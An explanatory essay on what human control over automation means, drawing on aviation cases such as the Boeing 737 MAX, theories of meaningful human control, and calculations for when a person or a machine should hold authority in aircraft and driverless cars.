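"Human control at all times" can describe three quite different demands.

The most demanding form of human control is continuous attention, in which someone watches the system and is ready to act at every moment. Level 2 automation requires this of the driver, and Banks and colleagues want it.

A weaker demand is for a standing override, which lets someone intervene at any moment but doesn't require them to keep watch. A train passenger who can pull an emergency handle has this kind of control.

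The weakest form of human control is correction over time. People may be unable to stop a particular action, but they can investigate what happened, change the design or withdraw the product. Car makers have this kind of control over airbags.

If automation may fail without warning, that is a reason to require people to watch it continuously. An override is useful only to someone who notices the failure, and a person who isn't watching may not notice in time. But people find continuous attention especially hard to sustain, because their attention fades when they have little to do.

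Shneiderman supports letting people correct every system over time and, for many complex tasks, override the system at any moment, but he does not call for people to pay continuous attention.

Another approach is to require more human control where the risk is greater. *Human-controllable AI* would let AI make routine decisions such as data entry alone, require human supervision for content moderation, and leave the final decision to a person in surgery or the use of weapons. Driving is hard to place on this scale. It is dangerous enough to call for a person's final decision, but much of it consists of small corrections that nobody could approve one by one.

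### Billings's principles for aircraft

Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center made the case earlier and in more detail in his 1991 guidelines. He starts from the law, which makes the pilot responsible for the safety of the flight, and concludes that the pilot must be in command.

The other principles follow from that. To command effectively, a pilot must be involved in the flight, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the systems that fly it. To be involved, the pilot must be informed, including about the automation, and so must be able to monitor it. Monitoring works only if the automation is predictable, since a pilot who doesn't know what it normally does cannot recognise when it goes wrong.

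Two further principles are that the automation should monitor the pilot, because people also fail, and that each should have information about the other's intended actions.

Billings turned these principles into rules for designers. Automation should never fail silently. It should not be able to cause a stall, excessive speed or contact with the ground unless the pilot has explicitly told it to, and perhaps not even then. Designers should not let it put an aircraft into a state the crew could not manage if the automation stopped. He called automation "insubordinate" when it goes beyond its proper authority, and gave the example of engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle whether or not the other engines are running.

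Billings said designers must automate tasks that are too urgent for a person and cannot be simplified. He acknowledged that accident rates had held steady or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, but he was concerned about a new class of accident involving misunderstandings between crews and automation. In one case, the crew of a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco did not notice that the automation was working at its limits. He thought they had become too remote from what it was doing.

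One of his remedies was for the automation to ask for consent before acting, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to stop pilots from consenting without thinking.

In his guidelines, Billings wanted compromises to favour keeping the pilot involved until the designer showed conclusively that the automation had no dangerous failures. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extended the approach to air traffic management. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, adopted his rule about command in a design standard that also requires automation to allow a manual override.

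His reasoning applies only partly to cars. Airliners have two trained pilots, who often have minutes to work out what is wrong. A car usually has one driver, with much less training, who may be only two seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

### What a working override needs

A button marked "off" does not guarantee that anyone can take control. An override works only if it meets five needs:

- **An independent path.** The fault that makes the override necessary must not also disable it.
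- **Information.** The person must be able to find out that something is wrong, and what the automation is doing.
- **Time.** The person must be able to notice, decide and act before the harm occurs.
- **Skill.** The person must know what to do and be able to do it under stress.
- **Authority.** The person must have permission to act, and the control must be strong enough to prevail over the machine.

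These needs affect one another. For example, better information and practice both reduce the time a person needs to take control. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show that an override can fail even when the crew finds the right switch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new automatic system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine factors that contributed to the first crash.

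On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not recognise that the stabiliser was the problem, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

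Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. The false reading corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays and set off a stall warning that shook his control column for almost the whole flight. The autopilot was engaged for 32 seconds and lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that a computer had calculated from the false reading.

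At 05:40:00, MCAS began moving the stabiliser, taking it from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds, on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower settings push the nose down. The captain pulled back with a force of about 90 pounds and briefly used the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which moved the stabiliser to 2.3 units. Five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again. The captain trimmed against it for nine seconds, and the first officer twice suggested the cut-out switches. The crew most likely used them at 05:40:38. When MCAS issued another command five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move.

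The crew had stopped the automation, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units and pushing the nose down. The nose rose when both pilots pulled on their columns and sank when only one did. About two and a half minutes later, the electric trim was moving the stabiliser again, so someone had evidently reconnected it. Five seconds after the pilots' last trim input, MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The aircraft dived into a field less than a minute later.

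The cut-out switches were independent of the faulty sensor and stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand, and air pressure on the tail makes that wheel harder to turn at high speed. The aircraft soon exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

Accounts differ on whether the crew tried to turn the trim wheel by hand. Clifford Law Offices interprets the flight data as showing that they tried and could not. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* notes that the first officer asked to trim manually but may have meant the electric switch. Either way, the nose would probably have dropped if a pilot had let go of the column to turn the wheel.

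The Lion Air crew had the least information. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, and the aircraft could not display an alert that its two sensors disagreed. The previous crew had also not logged the stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had issued a bulletin with a procedure for the fault, but the crew still got no explicit alert that the bad reading had also stopped valid commands from reaching the automatic throttle. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The only visible clue, which the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau mentions, was a display that continued to read "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1".

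The Ethiopian crew had little time. They reached the cut-out switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, while dealing with a stall warning, conflicting instruments and ground-proximity alerts. After each use of the electric trim, they had only five seconds before MCAS could act again.

Investigators disagree most about the pilots' skill. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the Ethiopian Airlines crew could have kept the control forces manageable, even after operating the cut-out switches, by using the electric trim fully against MCAS (AIN, 2022). The NTSB (2023) also complained that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. The Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air crew had weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication, which trainers had already noticed, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents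 Archives.

The pilots had the legal authority to overrule MCAS, but they could not physically counter it by pulling on their control columns. At the end of the Ethiopian flight, they were pulling with up to 110 pounds of force, and the nose continued to fall.

The NTSB's criticism does not excuse the design. One of the three crews that faced this fault landed safely, so people could handle it. But the other two were also qualified airline crews, and a safeguard that depends on doing several things in the right order within a minute will sometimes fail. The Ethiopian flight also shows that stopping a machine does not undo what it has already done, so a crew needs to be able to correct the aircraft as well as switch off the automation.

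### Tracking and tracing

The pilots of both flights were present, alert and struggling to control the aircraft. A theory that began in the debate about autonomous weapons explains why having such people at the controls may not be enough. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

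They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help an injured person, and still be unable to do it.

The first condition for a machine is **tracking**, which means that its behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. The test is what it would do if these were different. When the officer at the crossroads waves traffic through a red light, the usual reason for stopping no longer applies. A car that waits at the light instead of following the officer fails the test, even if it has obeyed every traffic light until then. The wolf program also fails, because its answer changes with the background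 when it should not.

The relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the person in the car, so a car that prevents its driver from speeding could still be under meaningful human control.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but expect its commanders to answer for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

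The Lion Air flight had a similar division, since Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS but the pilots responsible for the flight did not. Tracing failed completely if no one at Boeing both understood the danger and accepted responsibility for it. MCAS clearly failed at tracking, because it kept pushing the nose down when everyone involved had reason to want it up.

A person's presence alone satisfies neither condition. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but adds no reasons for the system to respond to and may have no idea what the button does. Operators therefore have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible, and pilots cannot carry it out if their manual leaves out MCAS.

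The theory requires human understanding, which an override cannot provide, but it does not require anyone to be able to intervene at the moment of action. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, planners could keep it under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane. The theory therefore supports careful design and correction over time more directly than it supports an override that is always available.

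Meaningful human control also requires somebody to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them, and people will disagree. Such control doesn't make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it. *Human-controllable AI* reports that the term "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective.

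### When the override is the hazard

An override lets people make things worse. Billings himself called human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, and wanted automation to make aviation more resistant to it. Some airliners of his time had computers that kept pilots from flying outside set limits.

Billings accepted such limits as warnings but was wary of making them absolute. In one incident, a pilot banked a large airliner at 50 degrees, far more than normal, to avoid a collision. In other incidents, pilots exceeded the legal limits on the forces that an aircraft should bear, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. He concluded that a fixed limit would have made those manoeuvres impossible, and preferred "soft" limits that a pilot can deliberately exceed.

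These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The report of the steep turn comes from a voluntary scheme, which receives no reports from pilots who override a limit and die. A crew saved by a hard limit might also not know there was anything to report.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a compromise policy for collision-avoidance systems. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency but can override it for specified reasons, such as when the other pilot is plainly ignoring the system. Pilots have less to decide in the moment because the policy settles in advance when their judgement should prevail.

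The danger also depends on what the override does. Handing the steering to a driver who has been reading may put the car in more danger than before. If the override instead brings the car to a controlled stop, the person needs to know only that something is wrong, though a car that stops in a fast lane may still cause a crash.

Better design can reduce these hazards, but it cannot guarantee that an override will do more good than harm. Where interventions cause more harm than they prevent, the case for letting people take control at any time fails, and they can only correct the system over time.

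## The case for giving control to whichever performs better

If an override can do more harm than good, one response is to give control of a task to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. On this view, neither should have permanent authority, and control should pass from one to the other when conditions change.

Engineers first tried to settle the matter by listing what people and machines each did better. A committee of the US National Research Council drew up the list in 1951 while preparing for a national air traffic control system. It thought people were better at improvising, recognising patterns and using judgement, and machines at reacting quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. The list, named after its editor, Paul Fitts, also credited people with better long-term memory, a claim that is now outdated.

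In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba reports that critics found such lists too general and lacking in numbers. The lists also assigned each task permanently to either the person or the machine, although a person who is better at a task in the morning may be worse at it after hours of work. Airline pilots change how they divide the work during a flight. They usually control both direction and height during take-off, may let the automation manage height during the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Engineers call this traded control, because the person and the automation take turns at a task and only one has it at any moment.

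### Uncertainty and the cost of mistakes

Missy Cummings would let uncertainty and the seriousness of the outcome decide how closely people and machines work together. She explained the role of uncertainty more fully in an earlier article, *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014). There she sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need, adding a fourth kind to three that Jens Rasmussen had described.

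| Kind of task | Example from flying | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding height, heading and speed | Automation, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning light | Possibly automation, if engineers have tested the rules well |
| Knowledge | Choosing to land on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines | A person, while automation organises and filters the data |
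| Expertise | Judgement gained from handling many different failures | A person, with help from automation |

Uncertainty generally rises from the top of the table to the bottom, but it can also make a simple task unsuitable for automation. Holding an aircraft steady is easy to automate because the instruments measure the error precisely and the computer corrects it at once. A person takes about half a second to move after deciding to, and struggles to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. If the instruments fail, the computer loses this advantage. When ice caused false readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the crew could not cope either, so handing an uncertain situation to people does not guarantee that they will manage it.

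Cummings discusses almost the same example of a police officer at a crossroads. In 2014 she called following a traffic officer's gestures "extremely difficult" for a driverless car, because computer vision was immature and coped badly with uncertainty. Under her rule, a person should therefore have done the task at the time, but the car should do it once it could read the gestures more reliably than a driver. Shneiderman gives the task to the driver because emergencies are unpredictable, which would still be true if cameras improved considerably.

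The other half of the rule, how critical the outcome is, can favour machines. Cummings told the NZ Herald that nuclear reactors are highly automated because people often react too slowly to push in the control rods in an emergency. *Human-controllable AI* would require more human control as the risk grows, but in the reactor, high stakes make it more important to give control to the machine, which reacts faster.

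The rule gives a designer the right questions but no threshold, and Cummings herself calls the allocation of roles as much art as science. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who divided automated work into four stages, also proposed criteria for deciding how far to automate each one. A designer first asks how the automation would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

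Their order makes sense because who does a task affects how well people can do it. A driver may steer better than a machine today but worse after five years of letting the machine steer. A comparison made before the machine goes into service would not show this decline.

Inagaki recounts that a National Research Council committee on air traffic control divided the work in a similar way. It wanted extensive automation for gathering and analysing information, but left most decisions to human controllers.

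### Misses and false alarms

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, replaced general comparisons of people and machines with a calculation for deciding which should monitor a system for failures. The designer needs to know how often failures occur, how often the person and the machine each miss one, how often each raises a false alarm, and the benefit of right responses and the harm of wrong ones.

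Suppose a failure is present with probability *q*. A monitor misses it with probability *m*, and raises a false alarm with probability *a* when nothing is wrong. If a miss does *M* more harm than a correct response, and a false alarm does *A* more, then the expected harm from mistakes is *qmM* + (1 − *q*)*aA*. The designer calculates this for the person and for the machine, and gives control to whichever has the lower figure.

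Whether a person or a machine performs better can depend on how common failures are. In an invented example, a person misses 20 per cent of failures and raises false alarms 0.1 per cent of the time, while a machine misses only 5 per cent but raises false alarms 1 per cent of the time. A miss counts as a loss of 100 units and a false alarm as a loss of one. If one case in 1,000 is a real failure, the expected loss per case is about 0.021 units with the person and 0.015 with the machine, so the machine should have the job. If only one case in 10,000 is a real failure, the figures are about 0.003 and 0.0105, and the person should have it. The result changes, even though neither has become better or worse at the task, because false alarms account for more of the total loss when failures are rarer.

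This makes "whichever performs better" harder to apply than it sounds. The answer depends on how common failures are and how bad each mistake would be, and people who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about how bad the mistakes would be.

### Who should abort a take-off

Inagaki applied the same kind of reasoning to engine failure during an airliner's takeoff, when pilots have a second or two to decide whether to stop. The choice depends on a decision speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. Below V1, the pilots should stop. Once the aircraft has reached V1, they should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing, because they may no longer have enough runway to stop.

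The rule is simple, but in that second or two the pilots must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to slow the aircraft. A careful pilot has good reason to hesitate, because the alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.

Inagaki built a mathematical model that included false alerts, pilots who misjudge the situation or cannot make up their minds, and the costs of wrong or late decisions. He then compared the expected losses once an alert had sounded. The best arrangement changed as the aircraft gained speed:

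- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

The pattern arises because a pilot who hesitates at low speed still has plenty of runway left, but one who hesitates just before V1 may brake too late to stop.

Another possible remedy is to leave the pilot in charge and improve the display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. In Inagaki's model, pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display helped them directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments he and two colleagues ran, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than passing authority between pilot and computer.

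Inagaki concluded that designers should not assume, without careful analysis, that a person must always have the final authority. This contradicts Billings, who wanted the pilot in command throughout. The disagreement is limited, since Inagaki would give the computer the final say only for a moment and in a situation that engineers can describe in advance. His result also depends on the probabilities and losses in the model, and the case for letting the pilot decide is stronger if the pilot rarely hesitates.

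People who most need help are often too busy to ask for it, which is another argument for letting the machine take over unasked. Inagaki quotes this argument from William Rouse, an early researcher on such systems. Laboratory studies give it some support. In one, people who had to choose when to switch on the automation benefited less from it if their workload could rise suddenly. In another, tired people were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to. Other experiments favoured leaving the choice to people, so the evidence does not support a general rule.

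Trading control also creates problems. A computer with the authority to take over can fail, and watching for that failure adds to the person's work. Switching control too often makes people perform worse. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 unintentionally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to keep descending without properly cancelling the command. The pilot pushed the nose down, the autopilot pulled it up in response, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki warns that these difficulties may be worse in cars, because drivers have less training and may not understand the automation.

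### When a human backup helps

Much of the debate about cars concerns a simpler arrangement, in which the car drives itself and a person stands by. Three quantities determine whether the person makes the trip safer.

Let the automation fail on a trip with probability *p*, and assume that every failure causes harm unless somebody prevents it. Without a backup, the risk is then *p*. A person who rescues a share *d* of the failures reduces this part of the risk to *p*(1 − *d*). But the person may also intervene when the automation is working properly, and cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. If the probability of this is *f* on a trip where the automation is right, it adds (1 − *p*)*f*. The risk with a backup is therefore

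*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p* only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which means the person must prevent more harm than they cause.

Suppose the person rescues half of the automation's failures, so *d* = 0.5, and causes harm on one in 100,000 trips when the automation is right, so *f* = 0.00001. These values are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the machine.

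| Chance that the automation fails (*p*) | Risk without a backup | Risk with a backup | Effect of the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00051 | Almost halves the risk |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000015 | Raises the risk by about half |

A person who can take over is a valuable safeguard in a car that fails on more than about one trip in 50,000. If the car fails less often than that, the same person, with the same skill, is a hazard, and the car is safer if they leave it alone.

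In practice *d* probably won't stay the same as the automation improves, because drivers lose vigilance and skill when they rarely have to act. If they rescue only a tenth of failures instead of half, the backup stops helping once the automation fails on fewer than about one trip in 10,000. Better automation can therefore weaken the case for a human backup both by leaving fewer failures to rescue and by making people worse at rescuing them.

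The formula also weights every harm equally. If each failure a person prevents would have done ten times as much harm as a needless intervention, the backup is worth keeping as long as the automation fails more often than about once in 500,000 trips. Designers can also reduce *f*, for example by providing a control that only slows the car gently.

### A machine as the backup

The formula also applies when a machine backs up a person. In that case, *p* is the chance that the person fails and *d* is the share of those failures that the machine corrects. The US Air Force has used a machine in this role in its F-16 fighters since 2014.

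Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). A decade before the system entered service, Inagaki wrote that in this design the computer first warns the pilot to pull up. It does nothing more if the pilot responds firmly enough, but takes control if the pilot does not respond.

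The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog, but does not have to do anything for it to work. This matters most when the pilot has passed out. Popular Science reports that two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada from the forces of acceleration, one in January 2020 and the other in July. The software recovered both aircraft. In the January case, it began the recovery when the jet was about 2,600 feet up.

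The official count on the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 10 people and 14 F-16s over the remaining life of the fleet, according to Edwards Air Force Base. It has already saved more people than expected. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher aircraft total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

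These figures are good evidence that the system rescues pilots, although some of the conscious pilots in the count might not have crashed. They don't cover how often it takes control needlessly, or whether doing so has ever caused harm. Pilots resisted the system at first because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, which honours the work of US government employees. The first rescue, only weeks after installation, changed many minds. The system takes control only when a crash is imminent, so it has few occasions to interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

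The US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026). Israel's defence ministry has ordered a system for its F-16s that can take over from an unconscious pilot, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

Auto GCAS supports the case for temporary machine authority, but it doesn't clearly count against human control, because a conscious pilot who disagrees can still overrule it. The designers changed what happens when the pilot does nothing, so that the aircraft recovers instead of crashing. The system's job is also unusually well defined, since almost no pilot wants to hit the ground and the computer can measure how close the ground is. The car at the crossroads has no such simple test for whether it should pass the red light.

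### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled earlier experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. It started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. All of the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested AI systems much weaker than today's.

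The results are values of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| What the combination was compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when making decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 |
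| The AI alone, when it was better than people | −0.54 |
| People alone, when they were better than the AI | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI's help than without it, but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. The gain for creating content could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The estimate of how much AI helped people, +0.64, may be too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which it helped.

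In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision. The negative figures therefore largely measure how much performance is lost when a person has the final say. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. When people made the final decision with the AI's help, they were right 69 per cent of the time. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference across the experiments.

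The researchers who studied hotel reviews also asked people to identify birds. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent, and people and the AI together reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

The bird experiment counts against always giving the whole job to the better performer. People did better than the AI overall, but people working alone would have done nine percentage points worse than people working with the AI. The gain came from relying on the AI for some pictures and on people for others. Designers can get that gain only if they know who is better at each case or each part of a task, and few researchers had tried to find out. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their results were too uncertain to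 show a benefit.

Newer work has strengthened the case for combining people and AI when their mistakes differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written medical cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out. This arrangement differs from one in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides.

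Tong's 2026 review reports the same weakness in decisions, but it pools results from earlier studies, so it doesn't show that the finding still holds for current systems. Tong adds that a long-term cause may be the gradual loss of skill in people who rely on AI. Giving people the final decision did the most harm in tasks where AI outperformed them, and there are probably more such tasks now because AI systems have improved greatly since 2023.

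None of these experiments resembles taking over a moving car. People judging a hotel review are already working on the task with the evidence in front of them, while a driver asked to take over may have been reading for half an hour. There is also no time to consult several drivers before the car reaches a junction, as one might consult several doctors.

### What an average leaves out

Giving control to the better performer requires knowing how well each party performs, and the automation's failure probability, *p*, is hardest to measure where it matters most. Suppose 99 trips in 100 are in clear weather, where *p* is 0.00001, and the other is in snow, where *p* is 0.001. The average is almost exactly one failure in 50,000 trips, the rate at which the backup in the earlier example makes no difference. Yet the backup would almost halve the risk in snow and raise it by half in clear weather.

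A supporter of flexible authority can accept this and let the person take over whenever it snows. That works if engineers know that snow is the problem and the car can detect it. But a good record in clear weather gives them little idea of *p* in conditions the car has rarely or never driven in, and an error in *p* can reverse the decision about who should have control.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 100,000 cars each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of crashing on a given day, there will be about one crash a day on average. If they share a software flaw that makes them all crash on one day in 100,000, the long-run average is the same, but all 100,000 cars crash on the same day. Human drivers make many mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at once. Two 737 MAX aircraft from different airlines crashed less than five months apart because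 they shared a design. According to the NZ Herald, Shneiderman wrote that the makers of that design had believed it "could not fail".

A shared design also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw in it can correct every car with one update. A human backup protects against a shared flaw only if drivers can recognise it and respond. Still, the diagnosis study gives some reason to value a second party that makes different mistakes, even if that party is less accurate on average.

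Vaccaro and colleagues note that most of the experiments they analyzed scored only accuracy, although a few rare errors may cause most of the harm in medicine or the courts. They think keeping people involved may be worthwhile if people prevent those errors, even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. In the backup formula, this means giving more weight to the failures that a person prevents.

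The strongest reason for caution is that performance changes. A software update or a new road layout can make a good system worse. If people have lost their skills, or the maker has removed their controls, nobody may be ready to take the task back. With the invented values used above, the backup adds about 0.000005 to the risk of each trip while the automation works at its best. If an update raised the failure rate to one in 1,000, the backup would reduce the risk by about 0.00049, roughly a hundred times as much. The backup would be worth keeping if such an update affected more than about one trip in 100, provided the driver still recovered from half the failures after long periods with nothing to do.

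A company could also guard against a bad update without relying on drivers, by detecting the rise in failures, stopping the fleet and restoring the old software. The machine would control each trip and people could still correct the system later, but every car on the road would have the fault until the company acted.

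## The case for cars with no human driver

Supporters of driverless cars would remove the person from the backup formula. Without a driver, nobody can rescue the car when its automation fails or interfere when it works. The risk of a trip is then *p*, the chance that the automation fails and causes harm, and engineers have to make *p* so small that the car doesn't need a human backup.

The argument for driverless cars begins with the dangers of human driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by US insurers. In its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey describes human drivers as people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Waymo lists speeding, impaired driving, distraction and unbelted passengers as the top causes of fatal collisions, and calls its system "inherently designed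 to mitigate or eliminate" them. A computer doesn't drink, get tired or read messages, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit.

A partly automated car relies on a fallible person as its safeguard. IIHS warns that supervising such a car is so monotonous that drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Requiring a human fallback also excludes some of the people who most need somebody else to drive. For example, a Level 3 car can't take its drunk owner home, because the owner must be fit to take over.

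Supporters conclude that the car should manage every failure itself. It only has to do this within the operational design domain its engineers choose, such as the mapped streets of one city. There, it must cope with whatever happens or stop safely.

Waymo adds that delaying the release of driverless cars does harm. It cites a RAND Corporation study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm. That argument depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when they are released.

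### How many crashes a computer would avoid

Driver error is the last failure in the chain of events behind more than nine in ten US crashes, according to IIHS's 2020 analysis. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimates that cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than a person and never being incapacitated. In the other crashes, drivers had made poor choices, such as the wrong evasive manoeuvre, and software could make those too unless its designers put safety first.

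The industry replied that its designers did that. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies, estimated that automated cars could avoid about 72 per cent of crashes (Claims Journal, *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*, 2020). Waymo's record since then is closer to the industry's figure.

### How a car manages its own failures

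In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, the driver turns the wheel harder, and if the engine dies, the driver coasts to the side of the road. A driverless car needs a backup system for each of these jobs. It also has to keep working after a fault, because shutting down at 60 kilometres per hour would leave it moving with nothing steering it.

Designers therefore duplicate the parts that the car needs to stop under control. A typical design has two steering motors with separate electronics, two ways of applying the brakes, two power supplies, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. The sensors also overlap. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, told regulators that its vehicle combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to cover every direction around it. The company wrote that the vehicle "will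 continue to operate safely even if certain systems become unavailable".

Suppose, for illustration, that a car's main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and that the spare is equally reliable but has to last only the minute the car needs to pull over. The chance that the spare fails in that minute is one in 600,000, so the car loses both about once in six billion hours. Because the risk grows with the time spent relying on the spare, a car with a fault should stop soon instead of finishing the trip.

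The calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently. If one fault in 100 disables both, because they share a software error or a leaking seal, the car loses both once in a million hours, about 6,000 times as often as it would if they failed independently. Two identical driving computers can also make the same mistake, just as three identical processors would all have mistaken the husky in the snow for a wolf.

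Duplication also depends on the car checking itself for faults. Each computer can send the other a regular signal, so that a missing signal indicates a failure. The software can compare the steering angle it requested with the angle a sensor measures, or check an object the camera detects against the radar. It also has to test the backups, such as a second brake system, because they could otherwise fail unnoticed before they are needed.

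Detecting that the car is leaving its domain can be easy or very hard. The software can check the boundary of the service area on a map and the permitted hours on a clock, but it has to recognise smoke from a fire by its effect on the sensors' view. Zoox recently recalled its software over how the vehicles navigate in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The stricter view of human control rests on the danger that a car will leave its domain without detecting it, and duplicating each part does little to prevent that.

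### Where stopping is dangerous

When the car can't continue its trip, the software has to choose a minimal risk condition, the safest state the car can still reach. The choice depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its spare power supply can drive on for a few minutes to a parking place, but one that has lost most of its sensors may have to brake in its lane because it can no longer detect whether the next lane is clear.

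A car stopped in a live motorway lane is an obstacle to drivers approaching at 100 kilometres per hour, some of whom will not be watching the road. Even with a damaged system, driving slowly to the hard shoulder may well be safer than stopping at once.

The case for moving is much stronger on a railway crossing, because a train can't swerve and needs a long distance to stop. The software should keep the car off the tracks until there is room on the far side. If a fault occurs on the crossing, almost any movement that clears the rails is better than stopping there.

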